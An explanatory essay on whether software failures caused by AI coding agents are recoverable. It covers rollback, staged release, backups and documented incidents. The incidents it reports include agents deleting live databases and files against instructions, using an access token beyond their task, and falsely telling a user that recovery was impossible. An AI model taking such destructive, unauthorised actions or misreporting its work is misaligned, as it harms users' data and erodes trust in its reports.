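# The recoverability argument: would a catastrophic software failure caused by coding agents be reversible?

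## What does the recoverability argument claim?

The recoverability argument is that large software failures caused by AI coding agents would be damaging but recoverable, because engineers can put back an earlier version of the code, restore data from backups and keep essential services going by hand in the meantime. On this view, coding agents are unlikely to cause a lasting catastrophe through software failure alone. The claim doesn't cover people who use AI to attack a power grid, or an AI system that sets out to gain power and resists repair.

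### Coding agents and how much they write

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software and runs commands, with limited human review of each step. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these tools, describes one as a large language model inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools to call. The model calls a tool to read a file or run a test, and the harness carries out the call and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends. An agent with the right permissions may run a bad command before anyone reads it, whereas a command suggested by a chatbot has no effect until a person runs it.

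Two companies that build AI models say that AI now writes most of their new code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* that AI wrote 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Both figures are self-reported, and they measure slightly different things. Redwood Research disputed an earlier claim of 90% for Anthropic in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*.

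The share of code written by AI looked much lower elsewhere when Fortune (2026) collected figures in January. Microsoft's share was about 30%, though that figure was already nine months old. A study in *Science* found a share of about 29% for US Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. These shares have probably risen since.

Review catches only some of the faults in this code. Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over its past code changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People who make the recoverability argument accept that defects will get through, and their claim is about what happens afterward.

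### The feared event

Suppose that thousands of organisations use copies of one model, and that the model misjudges one kind of routine job, such as clearing out database tables that look unused. Or suppose that their agents all read the same repository instructions (a text file, kept beside the code, that tells an agent how to work on it), which everyone copied from a popular template that contains a bad step. Each agent does the task its user set, and within days software fails or data disappears at hospitals, payroll firms and water companies that have no dealings with one another. A shared mistake can cause this without an attacker, and without any agent seeking power or coordinating with the others. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, warns of the same underlying weakness in the case of a deliberate attack. An attacker could exploit a flaw in one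 widely used model across every application built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

### The safeguards

Six ordinary engineering practices carry the sceptic's case, and all of them are older than coding agents.

A version control system, usually Git, keeps a history of the code so that an engineer can find a bad change and reverse it. It stores only the states that someone has committed, meaning saved to that history. *Make AI More Accurate, or Make Mistakes Cheaper*, an essay on undo features in coding tools, points out that an agent can pass through many intermediate states between two commits, and Git does not record them.

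Rollback means returning a running system to an earlier version of its code or configuration. It is often quicker than a repair because nobody has to understand the fault first.

In a staged rollout, engineers release a change to successively larger groups of machines or users and check for problems between stages. The first small group is called the canary. Staging the release reduces the blast radius, which is the share of systems or users that one failure can reach. If a change crashes the first 1% of machines, engineers can stop the rollout before it reaches the other 99%.

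Version control can restore the program that handles customer records, but not the records themselves. An organisation can restore those from a backup, which is a separate copy of the data. For that reason, the software engineer Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, lists secure read-only backups among the controls an organisation should have in place before it deploys an agent.

Manual fallback means running a service by hand while its software is down, usually at lower capacity. For example, nurses chart on paper, or a dispatcher takes calls with a radio and a map. This gives the people repairing the software more time.

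### The five premises

Put as a sentence ("we can always roll it back"), the argument sounds like one claim. It needs at least five:

1. People notice the failure in time.
2. The earlier state still exists, in version control or in a backup that the failure did not reach.
3. The recovery tools still work, and engineers can still get to them.
4. Enough people and spare parts are available to do the repairs.
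5. The harm done while the systems are down is bounded.

If all five premises hold, a software failure caused by coding agents ends with the affected systems restored at great financial cost, however many organisations it hit. This version of the argument is a reconstruction. None of the people named in this section states it in full, and most assert only one or two of the premises.

A rough formula helps to show how the premises fit together. Let *h* be the harm per day while the fault is active or the service is down, *d* the days until someone notices, *r* the days that repair takes, and *u* the harm that no repair can undo. Then total harm is about

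*h* × (*d* + *r*) + *u*.

Premise 1 implies that *d* is small, premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that *r* is small, and premise 5 limits *h* and *u*. The formula favours the sceptic's case in one respect, because it treats *h* as constant. A hospital can postpone operations for a day with little harm to most patients, but after a month some will have gone without treatment they needed. So a delay in repair can make each further day more harmful as well as adding days.

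"In time" in premise 1 also involves two deadlines. People must notice the failure before the harm mounts up and before the last clean copy expires. For example, Replit, a company that hosts software and sells a coding agent, lists seven days of history for live databases on its Core plan in *Data recovery*. If an agent wipes a table on Monday and the owner finds out on Wednesday, the owner can restore it. But if the agent's code has been writing slightly wrong balances for two weeks, every state in the seven-day window contains wrong balances, and premise 2 has failed because premise 1 did.

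Premise 5 also has a gap. It covers systems that are down, but software that keeps running and gives wrong answers does its damage before anyone declares an outage. For such failures, the sceptic has to rely on premise 1 again.

Critics of the argument have several kinds of counterexample, and these attack different premises.

| Counterexample | What goes wrong | Premise under attack |
|---|---|---|
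| Latent defect: a fault already in place that does nothing until particular conditions occur | The canary looks healthy, and every machine has the fault before it acts | 1 |
| Silent corruption: data that becomes wrong without any error | Nobody looks, and the backups fill up with wrong data | 1, then 2 |
| Common-mode failure: one cause that disables both a system and the backup or tool meant to rescue it | Engineers cannot log in, or the backups have gone too | 3, sometimes 2 |
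| Physical damage | Restored software does not mend a burnt-out transformer or revive a patient | 4 and 5 |
| Lost human skill | Too few people can run the service by hand or repair it unaided | 4 and 5 |
| Correlated failure: failures in many places at once that share a cause | Organisations compete for the same engineers, and none can cover for its neighbours | 4 and 5 |

A critic of the argument has to show that a premise fails at a scale, and in a kind of service, where the resulting harm reaches a whole society. If a single firm's backups turn out to be empty, premise 2 is false for that firm, but everyone else can carry on. The sceptic needs all the premises to hold in the same event, and a single cause could make several of them fail. For example, an agent with administrator permissions could delete the data, the backups and the engineers' own accounts without any malicious intent.

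### Three outcomes that the debate merges

Much of the disagreement comes from using "disaster" for three different things.

A costly outage is a failure after which the service and its data come back, whether in hours or weeks. It is called recoverable because the harm stops growing once the service is back. The word is a cold one, since people can be hurt during an outage and restoring a server does nothing for them.

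A failure causes a permanent loss to one organisation when something that mattered cannot be recovered. Vanlightly's example is an agent that deletes a live server holding customer data when no backup exists. Other permanent losses involve no missing data. Nobody can unsend an email that the wrong person has read, and IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) includes a warning that bank transfers, and actions outside an organisation's own control, are harder to undo. The blogger miclchen adds in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that most of the outside services that agents call act immediately and offer no way to undo the action. Such a loss can put a company out of business without much effect on society.

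An unrecoverable catastrophe is harm on a society-wide scale that restoring the software does not undo, such as mass deaths or the lasting loss of essential services. The recoverability argument claims only that this third outcome is unlikely. A deleted company database, which people often cite against the argument, therefore does not refute it. A fast recovery from a big outage is also weak evidence for the argument unless the failure seriously tested its premises.

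The second and third outcomes are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that misbehaviour by an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device might cause "catastrophically widespread data loss". This would mean many millions of permanent losses. People who lost mostly photographs and messages would grieve for them but still have water, wages and medicine. However, if the lost files included the only copies of medical, pension or land records, these private losses could together cause the lasting loss of an essential service. A sceptic who counts only the outages that ended would miss this possibility.

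### Who makes the argument

The recoverability argument, as applied to software and cyber failures in general, is older than coding agents. The policy analyst James Lewis, the insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer, the sociologist Charles Perrow and the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko have written about why such failures have not yet been catastrophic. Fewer people have applied the argument to coding agents, and those who come closest mostly describe how systems *should* work.

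Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, makes the argument most clearly. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, then told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and, in a reply quoted by The Stack, said Replit has "a one-click restore for your entire project state". By December, according to *Make AI More Accurate, or Make Mistakes Cheaper*, he had written more generally that coding agents will make mistakes and so must run on infrastructure where every operation is reversible.

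That is a demand that builders make premises 2 and 3 true. It concerns one customer's project on one company's platform, and it does not address the supply of engineers after a failure at thousands of firms, or the harm done while those firms wait. Masad also sells the platform, and its manual makes a more cautious claim than he does. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and that the owner of a live database has to restore it by a separate procedure.

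Masad has since gone further. In a 2026 Platformer interview, *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, he recalled telling critics who worried about insecure AI-built apps that "any problem AI could create, AI could solve". If that were true of repairs, premise 4 would be much easier to meet, because agents would add to the supply of engineers. He also said that Replit's engineers look at the code only when it is about to go live, and that the company is automating more of that review. Fewer people would then know the code well enough to spot a quiet fault, making premise 1 harder to meet.

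Like Masad, Vanlightly calls for reversibility, but he draws a more pessimistic lesson, mainly from a different incident. Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, mistook the failed command for a success, and destroyed a user's files by moving them one by one to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to undo the damage, it could not. Vanlightly argues that an agent that has lost track of the real state of a system may be the wrong thing to trust with the repair, so the means of recovery should be separate from the agent. His position is compatible with the recoverability argument, but it requires people to arrange for recovery in advance.

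In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor take the most developed position of the group, which readers could easily mistake for the recoverability argument. They recommend designing systems so that people can reverse any action that changes the system's state, along with fail-safes and automatic circuit breakers. For policy, they favour resilience, a term they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens for a system's capacity to deal with harm, built up before the harm occurs. They also want the main defences against misuse and misaligned AI to be "downstream" of the model, in the systems that a bad output would have to pass through. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan describes preparedness for catastrophic risks in general as unfinished but "on track".

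None of this is a claim that large software failures are recoverable. They come closest to discussing the feared event in the passage on consumer devices, where they call the data loss "certainly possible" and treat the concentration of so much control in one company as the bigger problem. Their remedy is to spread control out and build resilience. A sceptic can cite them for the view that societies are able to make software failures survivable, but not as evidence that societies have already done so.

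## How do staged release, rollback and backups undo a software failure?

Large software companies change their systems constantly, and some of the changes are faulty. The paper *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 300 deployments a day at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, each installing a change on running machines. The sceptic's engineering argument is that companies working at this pace already have a routine for catching bad changes, and that it works the same way whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code.

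### One faulty change, from commit to rollback

Suppose a clinic booking app has 10 million users. A coding agent rewrites the function that lists a patient's appointments, and the new version crashes for anyone who has never had an appointment.

The agent commits the change to Git, which starts automated tests that run the new code on made-up patients and check the results. Every made-up patient happens to have an appointment, so the tests pass. Li and colleagues explain that faults survive real testing for the same kind of reason, because the test environment differs from the live one in size, hardware, software versions and workload.

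A deployment tool then installs the new version on the canary, here enough servers to handle 1% of users. It also picks a control group of similar servers still running the old version, and compares the two groups over the same minutes. The control group is needed because errors also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the release. A network fault at noon, for example, would raise errors in both groups. If the tool compared the canary only with its own figures from the morning, the new code would appear to be the cause.

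Engineers often used to make this comparison by eye, from logs and graphs. In 2018, Google and Netflix released Kayenta, a tool that automates it. Kayenta runs a statistical analysis of measures the user chooses, such as error rates and processor use, and gives the canary an overall score (SiliconANGLE, 2018).

Suppose 3% of requests fail on the canary and 0.1% on the control servers. The tool raises an alarm, halts the rollout and sends the canary's users back to servers with the old version. This is quick because the other 99% of servers still run the old version. An engineer must also revert the commit in Git, or the next release will reintroduce the fault. If the canary had looked healthy, the tool would have extended the release to larger groups, perhaps 10% of servers and then half, and repeated the comparison each time.

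### A bound on the harm

If the sceptic sets permanent harm aside, the earlier formula becomes a rough upper limit on the harm from a change like this:

harm ≤ users × fraction exposed × (time to detect + time to roll back)

Lost service can be measured in user-hours, where one user-hour is one person without the service for one hour. A fault that reaches 1% of the app's 10 million users and lasts 20 minutes causes a loss of at most about 33,000 user-hours. A fault that reaches all of them and lasts eight hours causes a loss of at most 80 million, or 2,400 times as much. The smaller exposure accounts for a factor of 100 and the faster recovery for a factor of 24.

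A smaller canary exposes fewer people to a fault, but a rare fault then takes longer to show up in the error rate. The bound counts an hour without a booking app the same as an hour without an ambulance dispatcher.

### Switches, saved settings and backups

A feature flag, a setting that turns one part of a program on or off, sometimes lets engineers undo a change without reinstalling anything. The clinic app's engineers could install the new appointment list on every server with its flag off, turn it on for 1% of users, and turn it off again within seconds if it crashed.

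Many systems keep a "last known good" copy of their configuration, the most recent version that passed its checks. A machine that can't load its new settings may fall back to this copy without waiting for an engineer. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that some of Azure's network gateways did so during an outage on 30 September 2026, which it does not attribute to AI. After failing for about 30 minutes to fetch their configuration from a central service, the gateways applied their locally stored copies and reconnected their customers.

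Recovering data requires other tools. A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment. If the clinic takes one at midnight and an agent wipes the appointments table at 15:00, restoring the snapshot loses fifteen hours of bookings. With point-in-time recovery, the database keeps a full copy and a log of every later change, so an engineer can restore the copy and replay the log up to 14:59. The recovery point is then one minute before the accident, and the recovery time is the length of the replay, which can be hours for a large database.

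Snapshots and logs are often in the same cloud account as the database, so an agent with administrator permissions could delete them along with it. Nobody, including an administrator, can alter or delete an immutable backup for a set period. Keeping that backup off-site, preferably under another account, also protects it from a fire or a compromised login.

Operators can also drain a site (move its users elsewhere) or run a service in a reduced mode. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* recommends writing these responses down before a service goes live, and warns that they won't work if nobody uses them, because unfamiliar tools are dangerous. Similarly, an organisation that has never restored a backup doesn't know how long recovery would take, and may not have a usable backup.

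### What Microsoft measured

Gandalf is the system that decides whether a rollout on Azure may continue. Its main difficulty is identifying which change caused a failure, because about 45% of Azure's clusters (groups of servers) received several deployments in a day, and machines also fail for reasons unrelated to any deployment.

The system forecasts how often each kind of fault should occur, based on the previous 30 days, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. Each fault then "votes" for the components that engineers had deployed on the same machine before it, and "vetoes" those they deployed after it. A fault that was already common before a release therefore counts against blaming that release. With *Pᵢ* votes in time window *i*, and *B* vetoes, a component's score is

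Σ *wᵢ* × log((*Pᵢ* − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1)).

The windows are one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole time since deployment, with weights *wᵢ* of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a fault soon after a release counts most. Gandalf drops a suspect if fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault match its deployment. A classifier trained on past cases then determines whether to stop the rollout, based on how many machines and customers are affected. One version of the analysis runs every five minutes and covers the hour on either side of a deployment, and a slower version covers the previous 30 days.

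In 2018 Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early in rollouts to the machines that host customers' software. Li and colleagues report that 92.4% of its alarms for those rollouts were correct and that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf blocked 99.2% of the rollouts it flagged as suspicious before they reached production, the servers that ordinary customers use. That percentage excludes any faults it missed.

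The paper claims 99.8% recall for the services that manage those machines, which looks too high. Recall normally means the share of real faults that a system catches. In more than 1,200 deployments, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real faults, or about 95%. The 99.8% seems to be the share of all deployments in which it missed nothing.

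Even 95% is good, and the paper also reports that most catastrophic faults on Azure appeared within an hour of the rollout, which further supports the sceptic. But nearly all the paper's authors worked at Microsoft and were assessing their own system, on changes from before coding agents were common. The results apply to coding agents only if agents' mistakes appear as quickly.

People can also overrule such a system. When Gandalf stopped one update at the canary stage, the team responsible said the errors had nothing to do with their change, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage. The team then investigated and found that their change had caused the errors.

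### How engineers end the failures that get through

Gandalf's figures mostly describe failures that staging stopped. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studied failures that had become serious incidents in a large Microsoft service. According to a summary of the same title by the engineer Satarin (2023), the study covered 152 high-severity incidents in Microsoft Teams, including only those with a complete written review. The paper concluded that many severe incidents last a long time because existing methods fail to detect and resolve them quickly. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (2023), another study of Microsoft's incidents, also warns that poor monitoring delays both detection and repair.

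Two Azure outages from the end of September 2026 show what takes time in recovering from a software failure. According to Microsoft's reviews, AI caused neither outage, although one disrupted AI services, among others.

The first is the gateway outage already mentioned, which began at 20:30 UTC. Monitoring detected it 13 minutes later, and engineers then tried to shift traffic and add capacity. They didn't connect the trouble to an earlier performance change until 23:55. They began rolling the change back at 01:15, starting with one region, and finished at 02:15. The rollback took one hour of an outage that lasted nearly six. Engineers can't start a rollback until they know which change to reverse, so the harm bound should include the time they spend finding out.

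In the other outage, a routine deployment in Sweden emptied some caches, which are stores of recently used data, at the busiest time of day. Traffic to a service behind them rose to about 20 times normal. Servers that couldn't reach their database then failed an automatic health check, which restarted them, and the restarts put more load on the remaining servers. Engineers ended the outage after nearly six hours by changing the health check. Half an hour after service recovered, they identified the deployment that had triggered the outage. Rolling it back would probably not have been enough, because the caches were already empty and the restarts were causing more restarts.

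There is less data from outside Microsoft. DORA, a research programme at Google, has long asked software teams what share of their deployments fail (the change failure rate) and how long they take to restore service. In 2024 it added a "rework rate", the share of deployments that are unplanned fixes for problems in production (RedMonk, 2025). The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025), which draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, describes AI as an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

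If that is right, agents will cause the most trouble at the firms with the weakest pipelines, and Microsoft's results are a poor guide to those firms. The survey doesn't show how much trouble to expect. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the team measures AI's effects in standard deviations, and that the improvements it found were not huge. A hospital couldn't use standard deviations to work out how many hours its systems would be down.

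### Azure Front Door, October 2025

Azure Front Door is a network of more than 210 sites that carries traffic between internet users and the websites and apps of Microsoft's customers. On 29 October 2025 it failed for more than eight hours. The failure affected customers including Alaska Airlines, Heathrow and NatWest, and the Scottish Parliament paused its proceedings, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. Microsoft's own account, *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), traces the failure to ordinary software defects and does not list AI among the causes.

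A sequence of customer configuration changes, processed by two versions of Microsoft's management software, produced settings that the servers could not handle safely. The settings went through the usual rollout stages, and at each one the servers loaded them and passed their health checks, because the fault lay in a clean-up task that ran later. When the rollout finished, the system saved the bad settings as the new "last known good" copy. The clean-up task then crashed servers around the world. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the servers refused connections, whereas overloaded servers usually slow down first.

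Microsoft first blamed a defect that let the change bypass the safety checks, in a preliminary review that Netwrix (2025) reposted for its own customers. The later account weakens the sceptic's case more, because the change went through every check and passed.

Customers began to see errors at 15:45 UTC. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) reports that engineers blocked further configuration changes at 17:30 and began restoring a last known good configuration at 17:40. The newest saved copy was faulty, so they presumably had to use an older one. The outage ended at 00:05, almost six and a half hours after the restoration began. Microsoft has since made it possible to return to any earlier saved configuration with one click.

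Part of that delay was deliberate. Traffic had piled up unevenly on the healthy servers as others crashed, so engineers brought the crashed servers back in phases to avoid overloading them. But a follow-up, *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), also attributes part of the delay to a defect in the recovery process. Each server kept a local cache of customer configurations in a form ready to load, which allowed it to restart in about an hour. The defect invalidated the cache, so the servers had to rebuild hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours.

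Microsoft then set a recovery target of about 10 minutes. If engineers had met that target in October, but started the rollback when they actually did, the outage would have lasted about two hours. The company also added a separate process to each server, called the Food Taster, which loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. In a January 2026 drill, engineers gave the Food Taster a faulty configuration. It crashed as intended, the update halted within about five seconds, and no customer traffic was affected. The drill is good evidence that this safeguard would contain a repeat of the October failure, but weaker evidence that it would contain a different kind of failure.

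The outage supports the recoverability argument because service came back the same day. It is also a warning, because the canary, the health checks and the saved copy all failed to stop the same fault, and the recovery process had a defect of its own.

### Changes that skip the stages

How carefully engineers stage a change depends on what kind of change it is.

| Kind of change | How it usually reaches users | What reversal involves |
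|---|---|---|
| Program code | In stages, over two to three weeks at Azure Front Door | Running the old version again |
| Customer configuration | Everywhere within 5 to 10 minutes at Azure Front Door before the outage | Restoring old settings and reloading them on every machine |
| Database schema (the layout of the tables) | Often all at once, because everyone shares one database | Converting the data back, including records added since |
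| Commands and automated actions | Immediately | A new action to counter each effect, where one exists |

Configuration changes are released quickly because customers want them to be. Someone blocking an attack on a website can't wait three weeks. But this speed is risky, because a new setting can trigger a dormant fault even in code that was carefully staged. The security company CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which AI did not cause, also went out without staging. After its own outage, Microsoft slowed the release of customer configuration changes to about 45 minutes, but by March 2026 it had cut this to about 20 and was aiming for 15.

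A schema change is harder to reverse because old code may not work with the new layout. Suppose an agent merges the "first name" and "surname" columns into one. If engineers roll back the code, the old version looks for two columns that no longer exist. They have to split the names again, and some names can't be split reliably. Careful teams avoid this by adding the new column, keeping the old columns filled alongside it for a while, and deleting them only when nothing uses them.

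Mismatches of this kind cause real incidents. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), a summary of research by Liu and colleagues, covers failures in which parts of a system used incompatible data formats. In 40% of them, the mismatch was in shared files or database tables, for example after an upgrade changed a table's schema. The other 60% came from changes to the messages that services exchange.

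Commands are the biggest gap in the sceptic's case because they may not go through the pipeline. Azure Front Door had a smaller outage on 9 October 2025, also with no reported role for AI. The protection system had correctly blocked some faulty data, but engineers then cleaned up the stuck records by hand in a way that bypassed the system, and the data spread beyond the canary sites. The failure affected about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa.

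A coding agent with the same permissions could run the same clean-up, and there would be no Git commit to revert. The remedy is to put such commands through staged release too. Microsoft now requires this at Azure Front Door, where even internal clean-up and maintenance must pass the same health checks as any other configuration change. An organisation that lets an agent run commands directly on a live database lacks this protection, even if its release pipeline is good.

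## What have coding agents broken so far, and what was recovered?

In most of the best-documented accidents with coding agents, the agent ran a command on live data or servers. Recovery depended on whether another copy existed.

### Three databases that came back

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, even though he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, the agent falsely claimed that rollback would not work, saying that it did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every earlier version. Replit still had the data, but a user who believed the agent would have given up on recovering it.

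Newer models can make the same mistake. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the Replit incident offline as a bug-fixing task. A code freeze was in force, and the automated tests ran on the live database and wiped it. Current models deleted the live records in about half of the sessions. In a control version, where the tests used a temporary database, the records survived all 15 sessions. The researchers couldn't see Replit's logs, so they tested the explanation given in news reports, which may be incomplete.

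The second database held years of course data for the site DataTalks.Club. In February 2026 its engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud servers based on a file listing what exists. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left that file out of date. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which removed the live site, its database and the automatic snapshots. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, report that the data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon Web Services (AWS) support held internally. Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*).

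The third case is the most disputed. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups Railway kept in the same volume.

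PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day, before the data was recovered. He wrote that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Customers were arriving at rental desks that Saturday, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

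That Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes. Cooper counted from when he connected with Crane. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days after the deletion.

According to Railway, Crane thought the data had gone because the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery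 as "apparently in full". But a month later the security company Cyera said, in Halamish and Tokarev's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), that PocketOS had lost some recent data permanently. That claim fits Crane's first post but not what he and Railway said afterwards, so it is probably out of date.

The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane says he created it only to add and remove web domains, that nothing warned him it could delete volumes, and that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says Railway had four levels of access and this token had the widest, though he concedes that the sign-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both agree that the token allowed the deletion. Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used did not, and Railway has since added the delay there too.

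### Files that did not come back

In September 2026 a developer asked a Claude Code agent to repair a set of programs for analysing stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case to the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes, 48,218 of them live.

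The developer could not restore the files from Git because the deletion also destroyed its object store, where Git keeps the contents of every saved version. Git could still list thousands of filenames, but the developer had no copy of the files on a remote server. Other users suggested file recovery software, but TechRadar does not report that any of it worked. The story comes from one Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, where both companies gave accounts.

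### Two cases where the agent's role is disputed

According to press reports that Halamish and Tokarev summarise, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was troubleshooting a live AWS system in December 2025, and its fix was to "delete and recreate" part of that system. The resulting outage of AWS's cost-analysis service lasted about 13 hours. Neither Halamish and Tokarev nor Nolan mentions any lost data.

Amazon calls the outage a "user error". That is compatible with the press account, because an engineer may have given the agent too much access and the agent may then have used it badly. A similar dispute arose in March 2026, after Amazon's website and app failed. Nolan writes that internal documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and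 that AI did not cause it. Outsiders can't settle either dispute without Amazon's logs.

The case of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish television show, is even weaker evidence about agents. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent with access to the production company's server had deleted the finished season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Wang and colleagues therefore classify the story as contradicted by its own source. Digital Trends adds that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement.

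Regardless of who deleted the season, the backup system had failed and the edit was lost. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but it will take several months' work. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November 2026 to an unspecified date in 2027.

| Case | Copy that survived | Time to recover | Lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Earlier versions held by Replit | Unclear | Nothing reported |
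| AWS and Kiro | Unclear | About 13 hours | Nothing reported |
| DataTalks.Club | Snapshot held by AWS support | A day | Nothing reported |
| PocketOS | Railway's off-site backup | About two days | Apparently nothing |
| Stock-options files | None reported | No recovery reported | 48,218 files and their Git history |
| Television edit | Raw footage | Months of re-editing | The finished edit |

### How many cases there are

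Famous cases are a poor sample, because a deletion that someone reverses in five minutes rarely makes the news. To get a wider sample, Cyera's researchers collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents dating from September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand.

Halamish and Tokarev report that 344 of the incidents concerned companies and that 137 of those caused actual damage: 65 deletions, 30 disruptions of a service or physical system, 23 cases of silently wrong data or false reports, and 19 financial losses. Not all of these involved coding agents, since the examples include stalled robotaxis and a trading agent that lost money. The report's three main categories contain only 218 of the 344 incidents, and Halamish and Tokarev don't account for the other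 126.

Cyera sells data security to companies that are adopting AI, so it benefits if they are worried. But it relies on public reports, which probably makes its count too low, because firms have good reasons to keep an embarrassing deletion quiet. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Token Security, 65% of organisations said AI agents had caused them at least one cybersecurity incident in the past year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. That figure covers every kind of agent and many minor incidents, but it implies far more than 344 cases, which suggests that firms often do keep incidents quiet. The 23 silent failures are probably the most undercounted, because firms can't report faults they haven't noticed.

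Cyera did not publish a recovery rate. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) come closer to one in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and examined the consequences in 207 of them, all real incidents or demonstrated attacks. Where the outcome was known, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, 17% involved partial loss and 23% involved total loss.

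So "mostly repaired" is true of this sample, but only by 60% to 40%. The sample probably makes recovery look harder than it is for a well-run company, because it comes largely from individual users' complaints and includes leaked passwords, which no backup can make secret again. The study also gives some support to the sceptic's first premise, that people notice failures in time. Where the reports showed when users noticed the harm, 83% had noticed it immediately.

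### Was the surviving copy out of the agent's reach?

Kaya and colleagues conclude that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. The stock-options case is consistent with their conclusion, because the agent there could reach both the files and the Git store.

This is partly true by definition, since any copy that survives is one the agent did not destroy. The useful claim is that an organisation can arrange such a copy in advance and rely on it. Kaya and colleagues tested this by running scripts of 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting every row, on four common database systems, with no AI involved. When they had first set up the minimum backup that each system's makers recommend, they recovered every protected record. On two of the systems, though, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created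 remained after the restoration.

The researchers also let small AI models work on nine database systems with no backup prepared. The damage depended heavily on each system's default settings. Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and it permanently lost no protected records in 432 trials. On MySQL and SQLite, 15% of trials ended in permanent loss. The gap is partly due to the set-up, because the researchers had cleared a MySQL log that might have helped with recovery. In more than half of the trials with losses, the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table, often because its task was to tidy up and the copy looked like clutter. Even an agent that is following instructions can easily destroy a backup stored beside the original.

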